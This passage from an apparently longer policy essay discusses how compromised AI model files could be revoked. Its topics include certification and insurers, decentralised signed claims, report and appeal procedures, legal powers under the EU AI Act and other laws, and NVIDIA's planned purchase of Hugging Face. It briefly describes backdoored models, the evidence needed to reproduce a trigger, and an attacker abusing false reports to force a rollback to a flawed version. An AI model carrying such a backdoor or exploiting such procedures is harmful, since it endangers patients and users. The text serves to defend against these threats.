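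Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme before governments do, by refusing to cover uncertified systems. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators would each be able to end an authorisation. An insurer might revoke too readily, because it pays for a patient's injury but not for the extra work when nurses have to sort patients by hand after a revocation.

Letting any one of several bodies revoke a model's certificate catches more compromised models but also causes more mistakes. Suppose each of three bodies has a 1% chance per year of revoking a sound model by mistake. If any of them can act alone, the chance of a wrongful revocation is $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. If two have to agree, it falls to about 0.03%. But if each has an 80% chance of acting in time when a model is compromised, at least one acts in 99.2% of cases and at least two in only 89.6%. These numbers are invented,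 and they assume that the bodies judge independently, which they would not if all three relied on the same news report. A reasonable compromise would let any one body suspend a certificate and require two to revoke it.

Saparning describes no way to appeal and reports no trial of the system. He also predicts that whoever controls certification would gain "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents", which he presents as a strategic advantage. A hospital therefore has reason to ask who will own the certifier. An organisation that earns money from certificates has an incentive to make them compulsory and may be reluctant to revoke its best customers' certificates.

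### Letting each verifier decide

CoSAI prefers to leave these decisions to users. Under what it calls the claimant model, the hospital chooses whose signed claims to believe. Other organisations can add their own signed claims about a model's capabilities. CoSAI argues this makes it easier to react to a compromise, because users can change their policies without a strong formal system.

CoSAI's examples concern a model's origin and properties, but a revocation can take the same form, such as "nobody should use model X, as attested by identity A". The hospital could block a model if the laboratory or the national cybersecurity agency revoked it, suspend it if two of five named security companies did, and alert its staff to any other notice. Tenable's advice about three Hugging Face organisations was an informal claim of this kind.

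The advantage is that no single institution can switch off a model everywhere. If a security company repeatedly issued false warnings, the hospital could stop accepting its warnings. A government that wanted to suppress a lawful model would have to persuade or compel many users separately.

The arrangement also has drawbacks. A small clinic can't investigate the reliability of dozens of organisations, so it would probably accept the default list in its software. The software's maker would then make most of the decisions, as browser makers do for web certificates. A wrongly blocked publisher might have to persuade the maker of every default list to reverse the decision. And patients would have no say if a hospital ignored a justified warning because replacing its model would be expensive.

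Decentralised trust is still the best starting point for openly available models, because nobody can enforce one registry's decisions on every copy. It works less well where one organisation's choice can seriously harm other people. There, a public authority has a good case for setting a minimum list of revocations that everyone must follow, while leaving users free to block more.

### What a revocation procedure has to settle

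The registry should let anyone report a model, since outsiders discovered many of the compromises described earlier. To prevent the registry from later denying that it received a report, the reporter could put the report's digest in a public log. This would prove that the report existed at that time without revealing the backdoor to criminals. Web certificate authorities already have to investigate within 24 hours of receiving a report and send preliminary findings to both the reporter and the certificate's owner within that time.

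The evidence needed depends on the fault. For a stolen account, the registry needs the disputed log entries and confirmation from the real owner through another channel. For a backdoor, the reporter should supply the trigger, the model's answers and a digest of the weights, so that another laboratory can repeat the test. If the trigger is unknown, training records may be the only useful evidence, and the registry may need the publisher's cooperation to get them.

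Repeating a test can change the decision considerably. Suppose that 5% of backdoor reports are true. A second laboratory reproduces 90% of the real backdoors, but through mistakes it also appears to confirm 2% of the false reports. If it confirms a report, the probability that the report is true becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 70\%.$$

If a day of using a compromised model does ten times as much harm as a day without a sound one, the registry should suspend a model when the probability that it is compromised exceeds about 9%, under the rule given earlier for failing closed. The probability is below that threshold after the original report, but well above it once the report is confirmed. The registry should therefore arrange a quick second test before it suspends a model, unless the possible harm is much greater.

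A suspension should have an end date, so that an overworked registry can't leave a model suspended indefinitely. The registry should immediately tell the publisher about the suspension and the reasons for it, and should not rely only on the publisher's account, which an attacker may have taken over. An appeal should go to people who did not make the original decision. If the publisher wins, the registry should sign and log the reinstatement as carefully as the suspension. If the publisher repairs the model instead, the repaired files need a new record, and the old ones should stay revoked.

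Copyright law already has a procedure with many of these steps. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website must remove material promptly after a valid complaint if it wants protection from liability. The person who posted the material can object, and the site then restores it 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can be liable for the damage. The law also protects sites that remove material in good faith.

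A model registry could borrow the rules on false complaints and good faith, but the timetable is poorly suited to security. Two weeks is too long for a hospital to lose a sound model, and removing models without any test would make it easy for companies to misuse the procedure against competitors. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires hubs to give reasons when they remove content as illegal or against their terms, and larger platforms must offer a way to complain. These rules would probably apply when a hub removed a model, but not when a security company published a revocation list.

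A registry liable only for wrongful revocations will hesitate to revoke, while one liable only for late revocations will revoke on weak evidence. A sensible rule would protect decisions that followed the published procedure and make the registry liable for ignoring a credible report or skipping the required checks. The publisher should remain responsible for the faulty model itself.

### Wrongful and late revocations

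A late revocation allows harm to continue. If the backdoor in version 1.0 exposes patients' records, no later decision can make those records secret again. A wrongful revocation is easier to reverse, but it can affect every user at once. It can also cause harm later, because a hospital that loses its triage model to a false alarm may switch off the revocation check.

An attacker might want a wrongful revocation. If the hospital keeps an older version of its model as a backup, and the attacker knows of a flaw in that version, a false report about the new version could make the hospital switch back to the flawed one.

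In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had checked the ownership of some websites incorrectly. The industry's rules required it to revoke about 83,000 certificates within 24 hours, though there was no sign that anyone had misused them. Some customers ran critical services and could not replace their certificates in time. One of them, the health benefits company Alegeus, got a court order that temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert gave some customers several more days.

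A strict deadline makes it hard for an authority to favour important customers, but this one applied regardless of how dangerous the mistake was or whether customers could cope. A model registry should set shorter deadlines for more dangerous problems. It could suspend a model within hours if someone has shown a working backdoor, and give users two weeks' notice if the publisher has only misreported a test score. The registry should also publish any extension, or the largest customers will get the most time.

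### Existing legal powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

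The Act also sets out part of a procedure. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to serious risks. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, under rules the Act takes from EU product law. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

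This power is directed at the provider, so it doesn't reach every copy. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it, but a company can't do any of these to weights that other people have downloaded. The power may also not apply to the hospital's triage model, which may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. If the model counts as a medical device, national authorities can order its withdrawal under the EU's medical device rules instead.

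New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of the most advanced models to register with a state office. It registers companies rather than individual model files, so a hospital couldn't use the registration to check a file's digest. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it creates no registry of models and gives officials no specific power to withdraw a model.

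None of these laws appears to require a signed, machine-readable revocation of a model. The closest existing duty is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to inform affected users about actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, "where appropriate" in a structured, machine-readable format. It is unclear whether model weights alone count as software, and the law excludes medical devices. It also requires a warning about a fault, not a statement that a file with a particular digest must no longer be used.

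The AI Act's planned public database of high-risk systems also comes close, because providers will have to state whether a system is on the market, no longer on the market or recalled, and under the Act the database should be machine-readable. But the registration duty does not apply yet, and the required entries describe whole systems without listing digests of their models. A regulator could make the database much more useful for revocation by adding the digests and signing each change of status.

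### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face's hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. If the purchase goes ahead, a model publisher will own the hub that distributes its competitors' models.

Hugging Face had been wary of this kind of influence. According to Fortune (2026), it turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. According to DW, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, now says it will remain an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team".

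NVIDIA has promised that the Hugging Face hub will stay open to the whole AI industry, support models from every developer and work with rival processors and cloud services, and that developers will not need NVIDIA's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these promises, reports that the first three appear in NVIDIA's filing with the US financial regulator. The hardware promise comes from the company's founder, Jensen Huang, and is not in the filing.

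The deal has not closed. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such inquiries do not necessarily lead to legal action. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reported that the companies still expected to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval.

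The promises became less certain when Huang resigned as chief executive in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern about whether a new leader would support open models as strongly. EconoTimes says he returned on 1 December, although larger outlets do not appear to have confirmed this. Users of the hub should give more weight to commitments that a court or regulator can enforce than to those that depend on a particular executive.

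Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says it is worth watching whether NVIDIA will steer developers towards its own products. The deal's main promises concern access and hardware. They do not cover how the hub will handle reports of compromised models, which matters more for revocation. Suppose Hugging Face receives two equally convincing reports on the same morning, one about an NVIDIA model and one about a competitor's. It could suspend the competitor's model by noon and spend two weeks investigating NVIDIA's. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, and outsiders would not notice the unequal treatment unless they knew when each report had arrived.

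The hub would also have confidential information that NVIDIA could use, such as unpublished reports of flaws in rivals' models and records of which companies had downloaded those models. Trust would also become more concentrated, because a hospital could download an NVIDIA model from an NVIDIA-owned hub, check it against NVIDIA's signature and run it on a processor whose hardware evidence NVIDIA certifies. Checking the publisher's signature gives no protection when the publisher owns the distributor, or when the distributor withholds a revocation notice.

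The purchase also has arguments in its favor. Investigating reports about more than three million models is expensive, and Fortune puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at roughly $150 million. NVIDIA says its engineering and infrastructure can improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. A hub's independence is of little use if it can't afford to investigate reports. There is also no evidence so far that NVIDIA intends to treat competitors' models unfairly.

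NVIDIA could reduce the conflict by giving an outside panel the final decision on reports about its own models and those of close competitors. The hub could log each report's digest on arrival and disclose its decision times for each publisher. If reports about NVIDIA's models took nine days on average and similar reports about other companies' models took two, anyone could ask why. The hub could also display signed warnings from outside organisations beside a model, even when it disagreed with them. Regulators could ask for these commitments before approving the deal, when NVIDIA has the strongest reason to agree.
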